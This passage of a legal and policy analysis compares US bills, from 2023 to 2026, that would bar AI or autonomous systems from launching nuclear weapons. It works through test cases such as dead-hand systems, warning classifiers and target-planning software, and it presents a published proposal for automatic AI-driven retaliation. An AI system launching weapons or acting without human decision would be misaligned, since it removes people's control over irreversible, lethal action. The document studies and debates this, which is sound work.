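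The word "can" in the directive's definition probably solves this problem. A system that *can* select and engage targets by itself may also have a mode in which people make those choices, and the directive treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous. Just Security gives the non-nuclear example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone but in practice waits for an operator's decision before it attacks. A nuclear system like this would be an autonomous weapon under the bill, but the government could still use it lawfully if people controlled all five elements.

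Supervised systems are harder to classify, because the directive counts them as autonomous. In the earlier example of a countdown with a human veto, the officer can prevent the launch, but the computer sets the launch time, so the system seems to fail the test. The Pentagon's best reply would be that an officer who watches the countdown and does not stop it has accepted the time. That argument is weak, particularly if the officer has fainted or the stop control has failed, but the bill does not define "control" in a way that rules it out.

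The bill also does not specify who the person must be, what they must know, or how long they must have to decide. Buck spoke of a "human chain of command and control", but any human would satisfy the bill's text, including an officer with no authority to order a launch. Other laws and procedures would have to address that case.

According to Just Security, neither "meaningful human control" nor the Pentagon's own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has a settled meaning. In a 2016 statement at the United Nations, the US defended the vagueness of the Pentagon's phrase, arguing that the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. The bill is more specific because it lists what people must control, though it does not specify how well they must control it.

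### Five test cases

The results below are based on the wording, which no court has interpreted. The first test is whether the system is an autonomous weapon under the 2023 directive. The second test, which applies only to autonomous weapons, is whether people control all five elements.

| Case | Autonomous weapon? | Human control of all five elements? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Perimeter-like system that a person arms and sensors trigger | Disputed if the targets are fixed | No, because the machine sets the time | Arguable |
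| AI that judges whether a warning is real | No | Does not arise | Uncovered |
| AI that drafts strike options | No | Does not arise | Uncovered |
| A human-launched missile that steers itself at the end of its flight | No, if a person chose the target | Does not arise | Uncovered |
| A person who approves a machine's recommendation in seconds | Only if the system can also fire without approval | Disputed | Arguable |

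Suppose a president arms a system modelled on the Soviet Perimeter during a crisis, and sensors alone can then trigger a launch at targets already loaded into the missiles. Whether the bar applies depends on the dispute over fixed targets. If the system counts as only semi-autonomous because planners chose its targets, the bar does not apply, even though a machine has launched nuclear weapons.

The better reading is that the bill covers machine launch at pre-planned targets, but the text does not guarantee it. The directive's glossary defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", which is more than listing it in a contingency plan. The semi-autonomous reading would also exempt machine launch of almost any missile with pre-planned targets, which would defeat the purpose of a bill about nuclear weapons. The case for coverage is much stronger if the system chooses between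 plans, for instance by firing at one country's bases or another's depending on where the attack came from.

Once the system counts as an autonomous weapon, the second question is easy to answer, because no person controls the time of launch. The president chose the day to arm it, but the sensors determine the minute it launches. A version in which duty officers make the final decision would probably be lawful, because the machine could not engage the targets without them.

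**AI that judges a warning** falls outside the prohibition. A classifier that labels a set of radar tracks as a real attack does not select or engage a target, and the directive applies only to weapon systems. The bill would permit the classifier even if the president relied on it entirely. This is the biggest difference between the bill and the 2022 policy. If engineers connected the classifier directly to the launch system, so that a positive result launched the missiles, the combined system could be an autonomous weapon, subject to the same dispute about fixed targets.

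Software that drafts strike options comes closer to being covered, because it selects targets. But the funding bar applies only to an autonomous weapons system, and the definition of that term uses "select *and* engage", so selection alone is not enough, even though the second part of the bar is worded "select *or* engage". A planning program that produces a list for officers to review cannot attack anything on the list, so it is not covered, even if it proposes every target and the officers change none of them. Under CSIS's argument that software linking detection to a strike should count as a weapon system, the bar might cover a program that also sent the approved plan to the missiles, but only if the program could act without the approval.

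The missile that steers itself is the simplest of the five cases. The directive lists "terminal guidance to home in on selected targets" among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. The Pershing II missiles of the 1980s already worked this way. Near the end of the flight, the warhead compared a radar image of the ground with a stored map and corrected its course. The bill would not prohibit a crew from launching such a missile at a known bunker.

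If a crew instead fires a missile into a forest with instructions to find and destroy any mobile launcher, the missile selects the target, so the bar applies even though a person ordered the launch. If the instruction is to destroy one particular group of launchers, the directive's exception for a "specific target group" may apply. Just Security gives the example of a tank formation that scatters before a drone swarm arrives, which makes it unclear whether the drones may hunt for the individual tanks. Mobile missile launchers would scatter too, and a missile that chased them separately might become autonomous partway through its mission.

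The last case is a person who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds. If the system cannot fire until someone approves, it is probably not an autonomous weapon, because the operator selects the targets by approving them. How carefully the operator decides makes no legal difference, so the bar would not apply even to an officer who approved a hundred targets in ten seconds.

The answer is less certain if the system also has a mode in which it can fire without approval. It is then an autonomous weapon even when used in the mode that requires approval, and the officer's approval must amount to control of all five elements. Critics would say that nobody can control the choice of a hundred targets in ten seconds. The government would reply that the officer was free to refuse, and that the word "meaningful" adds no standard because the bill defines "meaningful human control" as "human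 control" of the listed elements. The government has the better argument on the text, though a judge might hesitate to treat a reflexive approval as control. The bill could have settled the question by requiring the officer to see the underlying evidence or by setting a minimum time for review, but a minimum time would be hard to set for a warning that leaves the president only a few minutes.

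## Launch provisions in Congress since 2023

A bill that never leaves committee can still become law as part of a larger one. For military matters, that larger bill is usually the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes spending. Congress has passed one every year since 1961, and members use it to pass many smaller measures that would never get a vote of their own. Supporters of the 2023 launch bill tried to add their ban to the act for fiscal 2024, but that act became law without it. A year later Congress adopted a much weaker provision, Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 act. In June 2026 a Senate committee put an outright ban into its draft for fiscal 2027.

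### Section 1638 and the limits of a policy statement

President Biden signed the fiscal 2025 National Defense Authorization Act in December 2024. Section 1638 declares it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. It names three of them: the functioning of the weapons systems, the validation of messages from the command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires positive human action.

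"Positive" means that somebody must act before a weapon launches, as a crew does when it turns its keys. A computer that counts down and fires unless an officer stops it violates the principle, because the launch follows from the officer's inaction. Section 1638 is clearer on this point than the 2023 bill.

The principle applies only to carrying out the president's decision. Unlike the 2022 posture review, it does not cover the warnings and advice that inform that decision, so a classifier's false alarm could lead to a launch even if all three safeguards worked as intended.

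If the Pentagon wanted to operate a system that releases missiles when sensors detect nuclear explosions, the 2023 bill's funding bar would require a budget officer to check whether the money was legally available, and a department lawyer could stop the payment. Section 1638 is only a statement of policy. It does not withhold money for such a system, require a report about it, or forbid anyone to build or operate it. Courts generally use such statements to interpret other laws and do not enforce them as duties.

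The section is still stronger than a statement in a posture review, because a president can replace a review without consulting anyone, but only Congress can repeal a statute. Members can hold officials to the section at hearings, and lawyers can use it to interpret an ambiguous rule elsewhere. It is also stronger than the "sense of Congress" in the 2023 bill, which would have recorded only Congress's opinion.

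The fiscal 2026 act did little to build on it. LawAI, a legal research group, lists two requirements among the act's most notable AI provisions. Senior Pentagon officials must form a steering committee on advanced AI, and the department must develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. These requirements affect how the Pentagon tests and buys AI but don't restrict nuclear launches.

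### The bills of 2026

Congress returned to the subject in 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would ban nuclear launch by AI and limit autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

Several more bills followed within days of each other in June, as the Senate Armed Services Committee prepared to write its draft of the defense act. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced one on 2 June. Senator Adam Schiff introduced another on 8 June. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on the defense spending subcommittee and the Armed Services Committee respectively, introduced their own the same day. Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam co-wrote another proposal. The House's Human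 Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act came in July, too late to influence either committee's draft.

The nuclear clauses in the bills by Gillibrand and Schiff restrict the use of AI, whereas the 2023 bill's funding bar restricted autonomous weapons. Both bills take their definition of AI from a 2020 statute, which describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people. Under the statute, such systems also perceive an environment, build models of it by automated analysis, and use those models to formulate options.

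Under the new wording, a neural network that decides when to fire is AI even if planners chose its targets years ago, which largely resolves the dispute over fixed targets that weakened the 2023 bill. But a 1960s relay box that fires when three sensors all read above a set level may not be AI, because it makes a decision of a kind but hardly builds a model of anything. A ban limited to AI could therefore stop the newest systems while leaving the oldest and crudest dead-hand systems legal.

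### Gillibrand's ban and approval process

Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, deals with nuclear launch twice, and the two passages look inconsistent.

Section 3 requires the Pentagon to designate certain uses of AI as "high-consequence". The first category listed is AI that selects targets for a nuclear weapon or executes its launch or detonation. A senior official, at least an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, must approve a high-consequence application in writing before the Pentagon puts it into operation. The official must first make sure the department has tested the application realistically, reviewed its legality, recorded its known failures and given operators a way to override it. The defense secretary must notify Congress fifteen days before the first deployment in a category, or within 48 hours afterwards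 in extraordinary circumstances.

Section 6 forbids the same uses altogether. The department may not use AI "for the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon" or to execute a launch or detonation.

The Pentagon can technically obey both sections. Section 3 does not itself permit anything, so the department can comply by never seeking approval for a use that section 6 forbids. The overlap may simply be left over from an earlier draft. But courts try to give every clause some effect, and an approval process for something that is always illegal would have none. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that some nuclear uses must remain legal, and that section 6 bans only AI that makes the final choice of target.

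Other parts of the bill support that argument. Section 3 lists AI that supports lethal targeting decisions, for instance by recommending targets, separately from AI that selects nuclear targets. Section 4 allows AI to support analysis and recommendations as long as it does not replace accountable human judgment. On this reading, software that drafts nuclear strike options for officers to review would be legal with senior approval. On a stricter reading, a program that puts targets into a strike plan is used "for" their selection, no matter who signs the plan. The stricter reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, but Section 3's separate category for targeting support makes the lenient reading hard to dismiss.

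Gillibrand's bill also requires more of the person in charge than the 2023 bill does. For every high-consequence application, the accountable decision-maker must have, as appropriate, the "authority and practical ability" to pause or override it. The decision-maker must also have, as far as is technically feasible, the information needed to understand the basis for its important outputs. Approving a machine's recommendation within seconds, without seeing the evidence behind it, would be hard to reconcile with these conditions, so they at least partly address a case that the 2023 bill leaves open.

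It is less certain whether the bill covers early-warning software. Its definition of a high-consequence application mentions any use relating to nuclear command, control and communications, which would include software that judges whether an attack is real. But the mandatory list in section 3 does not repeat that phrase, and the definition refers to uses that the defense secretary designates. A secretary would have clear authority to include warning software in the approval process, but one who wanted to keep it out could probably argue that the designation was his choice.

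A separate clause in section 6 extends the bill to some systems that contain no AI. It forbids the Pentagon to "develop, procure, field, or employ" most autonomous weapons, which is broader than the 2023 bill's "use", so it would apply to a dead hand while contractors were still building it. However, the clause copies the Pentagon's definitions and exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which may include software that handles the "timing of when to fire". A relay box that launches missiles at targets planners selected in advance would therefore revive the old dispute.

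The exceptions to the nuclear clause are narrow in practice. Section 6 protects the use of AI for cyber defense and for warning of specific threats to bases and personnel, and a nuclear strike would be hard to describe as either. These exceptions seem to have been written with the bill's surveillance limits in mind, though their wording also applies to the nuclear clause. The bill also lets the Pentagon ask Congress to approve a particular autonomous weapon by joint resolution. That procedure refers only to the ban on autonomous weapons, so a resolution would probably not lift the nuclear ban unless it did so expressly.

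### Schiff's clause and its exceptions

Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would turn the human-in-the-loop sentence of the 2022 posture review into a prohibition. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI with the intent, purpose or outcome of "removing a human from the chain of decisionmaking" for actions critical to informing or executing the president's decisions. The bill gives starting and ending nuclear use as examples of such decisions, so the clause, read literally, also covers the president's other decisions.

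This bill's nuclear clause is the only one from 2026 that expressly covers the information on which a president acts. It would forbid the Pentagon from replacing the early-warning teams with a classifier that reported straight to the president, because that would remove people from an action critical to informing him. The 2023 bill would permit the change. Because the clause includes the word "outcome", the Pentagon could not defend the classifier by showing that its only aim was to save time.

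The exceptions at the end of the bill may undo much of this. One exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from the requirements of several sections, including the one with the nuclear clause. A classifier that processes radar tracks fits that description fairly well. If the exception applies, the clause protects human judgment in executing a launch but not in assessing a warning.

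A court would probably read the exception more narrowly, because exempting everything that is not a weapon would nullify most of the section. The section expressly applies to intelligence analysis. It also restricts AI that tracks people's locations or infers their religion, and that software is not a weapon either. Schiff could still remove the doubt by stating that the exceptions do not apply to the nuclear clause.

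Schiff's definition of an autonomous weapon suits nuclear forces better than the Pentagon's. It covers a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, so it includes a machine that only decides when to fire at a fixed target. His list of semi-autonomous functions also replaces the Pentagon's "timing of when to fire" with "providing input on timing". Under that wording, a system that suggests when to launch can count as semi-autonomous, but one that decides when to launch cannot.

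The improved definition does little to bring the crude relay box under the bill. The bill's design, review and testing rules apply only to weapons that use AI. Its list of prohibited uses covers more than weapons, but also applies only to AI. One design rule for unmanned platforms deals with lost communications, the situation in which a dead hand is supposed to act. It bars the weapon from attacking targets that no authorized operator has selected beforehand, so a retaliation system loaded with an approved target list could comply.

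### The ban in the Senate committee's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished marking up its draft of the fiscal 2027 act on 10 June, eight days after Gillibrand introduced her bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces the draft's provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI mainly to the Coons-Reed bill, with substantial parts from Kelly and Subramanyam. The Republican majority accepted these provisions into the base text, a considerable change from 2023, when the Senate launch bill had no Republican cosponsors.

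The draft would categorically prohibit the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association points out that the draft does not include Gillibrand's ban on AI for nuclear targeting.

Focusing on the decision to launch avoids several problems with the 2023 bill. A machine that decides to launch violates the ban whether or not it selects its own targets, and regardless of how the Pentagon next defines an autonomous weapon. Since the ban covers autonomy as well as AI, it may also cover a fixed-rule device that a ban limited to AI would miss.

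Its weak point is that it doesn't specify when a person must make the decision. Suppose a president arms a Perimeter-like system during a crisis, and sensors trigger it three days later. The Pentagon could argue that the president decided to launch when he armed the system, and that the machine merely carried out a conditional order. That argument is weak, because a decision to launch *if* something happens leaves open the most important question, which is whether it has happened. A sentence requiring a human decision after the warning would settle the matter.

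The word "for" may cause another dispute. A president who consults an AI model before ordering a strike has arguably used AI for that decision. If the law covered this, it would forbid much of the decision support that the Pentagon wants, including AI that checks whether a warning is false. The committee probably did not intend this, since the rest of the draft encourages military AI. The more natural reading is that the law allows AI to give advice and only bars it from making the decision.

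The ban is one part of a larger framework for autonomous weapons. Systems would have to allow human supervision, let operators intervene or end an engagement, include fail-safes for manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. The draft would also put into statute the review process and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Directive 3000.09, so the Pentagon could no longer drop them by revising the directive. The Pentagon's test office would be responsible for checking that the systems work. The same year's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, so the required testing might be less thorough than the text suggests.

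Elsewhere in the draft, the committee strongly promotes wider use of AI and keeps nuclear forces ready to fire quickly. The draft became *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), whose section headings mention both "Requirements for human oversight of use of force" and an "ecosystem" for AI agents "at scale and speed". Another section reinforces an existing ban on cutting the number of deployed land-based missiles below 400 or lowering their alert level, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). The committee would thus leave the final decision to humans without easing the time pressure that launch under attack puts on the president.

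### The texts compared

The table leaves out rules that apply to military AI in general. It gives the most natural reading of each nuclear provision, with the main disputes discussed above.

| Text | Legal form | Act covered | Nuclear targeting | Decision support | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill | Bar on federal spending | Using an autonomous weapon to launch without human control of five elements | Covered if an autonomous weapon selects or engages the targets | Allowed | None |
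| Section 1638 (law since 2024) | Statement of policy | Weakening nuclear safeguards, including human action to carry out an order | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None, but nothing is forbidden |
| Gillibrand | Prohibition on the Pentagon | Using AI to execute a launch or detonation | AI may not select targets | Allowed, with senior approval for high-consequence uses | Cyber defense, threat warning |
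| Schiff | Prohibition on Pentagon AI | Removing people from informing or executing the president's decisions | Not named separately | Allowed if people stay in the chain | Many, including systems that are not weapons |
| Senate committee draft | Prohibition | Using autonomy or AI for the decision to launch or detonate | No ban | Probably allowed | The ban is categorical |

After a president orders a strike, AI software might route the order through a damaged communications network. Gillibrand's bill might forbid this because the software helps to execute the launch. The committee's draft would allow it because the president has already decided. Gillibrand's wording protects the crews' role in the launch sequence more firmly, but it could also forbid a repair tool that makes no judgment about war.

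The committee's ban does not apply to a missile that hunts for mobile launchers and finds its own targets if a president orders its launch, because a person has made that decision. The 2023 bill would bar spending on such a weapon, and Gillibrand's bill would ban it if the missile used AI. The committee's clause is therefore the strongest of the three on who decides to begin a nuclear attack, but the weakest on how targets are chosen.

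### The House bill and the negotiations

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own draft of the defense bill on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, four days before the Schiff and Coons-Reed bills appeared. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes two AI provisions. One creates a program to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and the other creates a framework to approve and deploy AI models on Pentagon platforms faster.

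The full House passed the bill, H.R. 8800, on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives the vote as 219 to 206, while Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* gives 216 to 212. MeriTalk again describes the incident-reporting program and does not mention a ban on nuclear launch by AI. Short news summaries of such a long bill can easily omit a clause, so this is only weak evidence that the House bill lacks a counterpart to the Senate's ban.

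If only one of the two bills contains the launch ban, negotiators could keep it, drop it, or weaken it into another statement of policy, which would add little to Section 1638. Incident reporting is more likely to survive because the Senate draft also includes a repository for failures and near misses.

The Senate committee had approved its draft by 18 votes to 9. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* dates the vote to 12 June. All nine opponents were Democrats. They included Gillibrand, Kelly and Slotkin, who had each proposed limits on military AI, and Elizabeth Warren, an original cosponsor of the 2023 launch bill. They were voting on a $1.15 trillion defense bill, so their votes are weak evidence of their views on the launch ban.

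The bill stalled on the Senate floor for reasons unrelated to AI. A motion to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes it needed. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, cited the president's military actions involving Iran and the overall level of spending, MeriTalk reported. On 23 July, senators withdrew a motion to take up the bill, according to BillTrack50 (2026). They made another on 27 July, the last action listed in LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

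The Senate does not have to pass its own version for the ban to survive. For the fiscal 2025 act, leaders of the two armed services committees worked out a compromise from the House bill and the Senate committee's draft, and both chambers then passed it. The same route was open in 2026, but in early December the two chambers were still negotiating. There was no public sign of a compromise text, a final vote or a signature. The categorical ban was still a proposal, and Section 1638 was the only one of these provisions in force.

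The negotiators' deadline is 3 January 2027, when the new Congress convenes and all unfinished bills expire. Defense Daily reported that Democrats won control of both chambers in the November midterms. The sponsors of the 2026 Senate bills are all Democrats, so they would have more influence over a new draft. They would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Congress could also put a spending ban in the separate appropriations act, which provides the money that the NDAA only authorizes. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft dated 15 November, would fund the Pentagon until 30 September 2027. A restriction in that act would normally expire with the funding. The prohibition in the Senate committee's NDAA draft would be a better basis for a lasting rule, provided the final text did not give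 it an end date.

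## Four positions on a legal ban

Almost everyone who writes about nuclear launch wants a person to make the decision. They disagree about whether the law should require this and how much such a law would achieve. Supporters of the Senate committee's ban want Congress to forbid machine launch before anyone builds a system capable of it. The White House and the Pentagon prefer to write their own rules on military autonomy. Two deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, want the United States to have a system that can retaliate automatically. Critics of US launch policy think a ban would leave the main dangers in place. Some people hold more than one of these positions. Markey and Lieu, for instance, sponsored the 2023 bill and also want to limit the president's power to launch.

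### Ban machine launch by law

Nobody can undo a nuclear launch. Engineers usually make software reliable by using it, finding its faults and correcting them. They could not safely do this with a launch system, because its first serious fault could start a nuclear war, and a good record in exercises would offer little reassurance. In the summary of her AI Guardrails Act, Senator Slotkin calls some command decisions "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide" and insists that the launch decision stay with the president, according to CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*.

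Supporters also want a person to be responsible for the decision. Common Dreams reported that Buck called the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons without a human chain of command "reckless, dangerous". In *Lawmakers look to prevent AI technology from launching nuclear weapons*, Kim reports that he thought a human, and "probably more than one", should decide. In *Whither Skynet*, O'Brien (2019) quotes a 1970s IBM training document's rule that a computer must never make a management decision because it "can never be held accountable".

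After a large nuclear war there might be no court or Congress left to hold anyone to account, so the argument from responsibility is stronger when it concerns the moment before a launch. Unlike a machine, a president who will have to live with the decision has a reason to hesitate. Opponents can reply that people would still have built, approved and armed the machine, though each of them could truthfully say they never ordered that particular strike.

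Neither argument explains why the rule has to be a law. The sponsors want a law because policies change. In their press release for the 2023 bill, which Framingham Source reposted, they said the bill would protect nuclear command and control from "any future change in policy" that let AI make launch decisions. A new administration could revise classified procedures without telling the public.

That worry was hypothetical in 2023 but became more concrete in 2026. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association thought the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous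 weapons or for domestic mass surveillance.

None of this concerned nuclear launch. But if suppliers cannot set their own limits, the law is the only outside limit on the Pentagon, and Section 1638 does not make it illegal for a machine to launch nuclear weapons. A company's terms of use were always a weak substitute for a statute, because another supplier could offer looser terms.

Another reason to legislate now is that Congress can ban a system more easily before it exists than after a military service is running it, contractors depend on it and war plans include it. Lieu called the bill a matter of "responsible foresight". An early rule would also influence the design of the new command network. Lieu's 2023 amendment to the defense act would have required the Pentagon to set up a system ensuring meaningful human control over any nuclear launch, Fox News reported. That would have given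 engineers a requirement to meet from the start, whereas the bill only bars certain spending.

Support for legislation extends beyond the sponsors and arms control groups. The John Quincy Adams Society, which favors a restrained foreign policy, published an analysis in 2025 that recommends writing the human-in-the-loop rule into federal law. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (Center for American Progress, October 2026), Allison McManus urged Congress to use the fiscal 2027 defense act to put "robust guardrails" on military AI in general.

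The weakest argument for the 2023 bill concerns the faults of current AI models. "We don't actually know how these [models] work," Lieu said in remarks published by his office. He also warned that they "hallucinate", giving fluent answers that are false, and concluded that national security decisions always need a human in the loop. These faults are a good reason to distrust an AI adviser, but the bill does not limit advisers. It would also bar some fixed-rule devices, which do not have these faults. The arguments from irreversibility and responsibility fit the bill better because they apply to any machine, however reliable.

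### Leave it to policy

The United States already has a policy of human control, which as written is broader than the 2023 bill. People who think the policy is enough can argue that a statute would do little good, because it would forbid something no administration intends to do. They can also argue that it would do harm, because lawyers would apply its wording to systems that nobody meant to ban.

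The Pentagon has argued for flexible rules on autonomous weapons. At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican subcommittee chair, asked Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whether the department's rules were keeping up with its spending. The budget request would raise funding for one autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. Michael replied that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating" and that the policy should change more often than in the past, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

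As examples, Michael said the Pentagon wants autonomous systems to hunt for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and a space-based interceptor that could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile releases decoys and warheads. He said these systems carry different risks and that policy has to account for that. The interceptor supports his case better, because 90 seconds leaves hardly any time to detect the launch, consult an officer and wait for approval. A law that required a person to approve every engagement could make such a defense useless.

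The White House objected to a much milder measure than a ban. The House defense bill sets out what the Pentagon should consider when it updates the directive, an approach the Arms Control Association describes as less specific and more deferential than the Senate committee's. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026), dated 21 July, criticized the bill's "imprecise language" and its demand for metrics on matters such as the degree of "human involvement", which it called difficult to define and measure. It raised similar objections to metrics and constraints for AI in decision support. It argued that the result would be a bureaucratic process that discouraged innovation and delayed new systems that would save American lives.

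Delay can be dangerous in nuclear crises too. O'Brien describes the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship that American cameras photographed in 1962 as it loaded at a naval base known for storing nuclear warheads, and again as it unloaded in Cuba shortly before the missile crisis. CIA analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963. During the crisis, American leaders planned to bomb and invade Cuba without this evidence that nuclear warheads were there. Software that matched the two sightings could have warned them. O'Brien firmly opposes automated launch, but his example helps explain why the Pentagon would resist a loosely worded law that made its lawyers hesitate over such software.

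The last part of the case is that the details of military operations belong to the executive. The administration makes this argument repeatedly in the same White House statement. It "strongly objects" to a clause that would require plans and analysis sixty days before any change to a regional military command, saying the clause infringes on the president's role as commander in chief. The objection that comes closest to nuclear command is to a clause that would make the Air Force's Global Strike Command the national center for integrating conventional and nuclear forces, which the administration says would disrupt arrangements that already work.

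A person who takes this view could also argue that a ban would be hard to draft. A short ban would leave disputes over what counts as a decision, a target or human control, but one precise enough to settle them might have to describe parts of the launch process that the Pentagon keeps secret. The Pentagon can cover those details in a classified directive and correct a mistake within months.

Michael was talking about conventional systems, and none of the White House's objections concerns a ban on machine launch. Their reasoning is weaker against such a ban. An official may well struggle to measure how much "human involvement" a targeting program has, but whether a person ordered a launch after the warning arrived is usually a yes-or-no question. The proposed bans cover the launch of nuclear weapons, so they would not affect the space-based interceptor. The objection about vague terms is much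 stronger against Schiff's clause on informing the president, or Gillibrand's on targeting, than against the Senate committee's narrow rule.

The redundancy argument has a similar limit. If no administration wants machine launch, a clear ban would do little harm, so the case for one depends on its wording. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the AI policy group Encode welcomed Section 1638 as a rule that allows AI in early warning and communications while people keep the final decision. Section 1638 avoids slowing useful automation partly because it forbids nothing, so it is poor evidence about the effects of a real ban. But Encode's support does suggest that some supporters of legislation are content to leave warning software alone.

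### Keep automated retaliation available

Some people want the option that a ban would remove. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Lowther and McGiffin argue that the president may soon have too little time to respond to an attack, and that an AI-based command system could solve the problem.

Their argument starts from the premise of deterrence, that an enemy will not attack if it believes the United States will detect the attack and answer it. That belief depends on American leaders having enough time to detect a launch, decide on a response and direct the forces. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive, and ballistic missiles cut that to minutes. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who estimates a flight time of perhaps six minutes for a hypersonic cruise missile, which travels at least five times the speed of sound. They also worry that stealthy cruise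 missiles, which radar may miss altogether, could destroy parts of the command system before the main attack. If an enemy concludes that the president could not respond in time, a surprise attack begins to look worthwhile.

The last steps of a launch take about three minutes, so a six-minute flight would leave only three minutes for everything before them. No process that depends on a telephone conference could meet that deadline.

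The six-minute figure is stronger evidence of a danger to leaders than of a danger to land-based missiles. At five times the speed of sound, roughly 1.5 kilometers a second at high altitude, a missile covers about 540 kilometers in six minutes. That is enough to reach Washington from a ship in the Atlantic, but not the missile fields of Montana, North Dakota or Wyoming. The attack that Lowther and McGiffin describe would be most dangerous if it killed the president before he could give an order.

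Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The AI system would then detect an attack, choose the matching response from the approved list and direct the forces to carry it out. They stress that the system would not merely copy the Soviet Perimeter, because it would respond to its own assessment of incoming weapons. Field (2019) points out in *Strangelove redux* that it would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion. The system would therefore be faster than Perimeter but more exposed to false alarms, since a false radar track is more likely than a false report of blast, light and radiation together.

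Lowther and McGiffin compare automation with three other responses. They do not flatly reject any of the three, and they admit that their own proposal has drawbacks too.

| Option | What it would involve | Drawbacks they acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger second strike | Absorb an attack and then retaliate, for instance with missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos | Many Americans would die first, leaders might be among them, and the modernization plan would have to change radically |
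| Preemption | Improve intelligence on enemy preparations and strike first when an attack looks imminent | It is "antithetical to American values" |
| Equal danger | Place missiles near adversaries so that they face the same time pressure and agree to negotiate | If one power such as China refuses, a race for first-strike advantage follows |
| AI-based command | Let software detect an attack and carry out a response that the president has chosen | The software cannot learn from repeated nuclear wars, and AI often fails |

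The article is more cautious than its title. It says that "artificial intelligence is no panacea" and that its main concern is the loss of decision time, whichever solution the country adopts.

Five years later they returned to the idea with more confidence and a more detailed design in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. Soon after taking office, the president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the response he had chosen for the most similar attack, but he would still have to give the order. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the nearest scenario and authorize the response itself. A president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the enemy so, hoping to deter an attack.

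As a safeguard, several algorithms of different kinds would have to agree before any part of the system passed on its assessment, and a person would step in if the algorithms disagreed. Lowther and McGiffin oppose using general AI. They also deny that their design would give AI the authority to decide, since the president would already have chosen every response.

Their best argument is that a president is poorly placed to make this decision during an attack. The president does not take part in the regular command exercises, so he would face those few minutes without practice, which they call "on-the-job training at its worst". A president who has thought calmly about each kind of attack in advance might choose more wisely than one who has just learned that he may be about to die.

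This is a strong reason to prepare presidents better, which the manual mode would do. It is a weaker reason for the automatic mode, because a president who chooses a response in advance still cannot judge in advance whether a particular warning is real. The safeguards do not solve this problem. Algorithms of different designs may all produce the same wrong result if they use the same corrupted data. When their results differ, the system must wait for a person, so an ambiguous attack would bring back the delay that automation was supposed to remove.

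Every version of a ban would probably allow the manual mode if the software only advised the president, though Gillibrand's might require senior approval and raise questions about nuclear targeting. The automatic mode, however, would contradict the principle of positive human action in Section 1638. The 2023 bill would probably cover it too, because the system would choose between responses. Under the Senate committee's draft, which is ambiguous about timing, Lowther and McGiffin could argue that the president had already made the decision.

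The original article drew quick replies. O'Brien argues that it exaggerates the threat. He writes that a hypersonic glide vehicle on a long flight is slower than an ordinary long-range missile, so it gives the president more time, even though its target is harder to predict. Submarines near the coast have threatened Washington with cruise missiles for decades. Russia's new nuclear torpedo could hit coastal cities and submarine bases but not STRATCOM in Nebraska, and some American missile submarines are always at sea.

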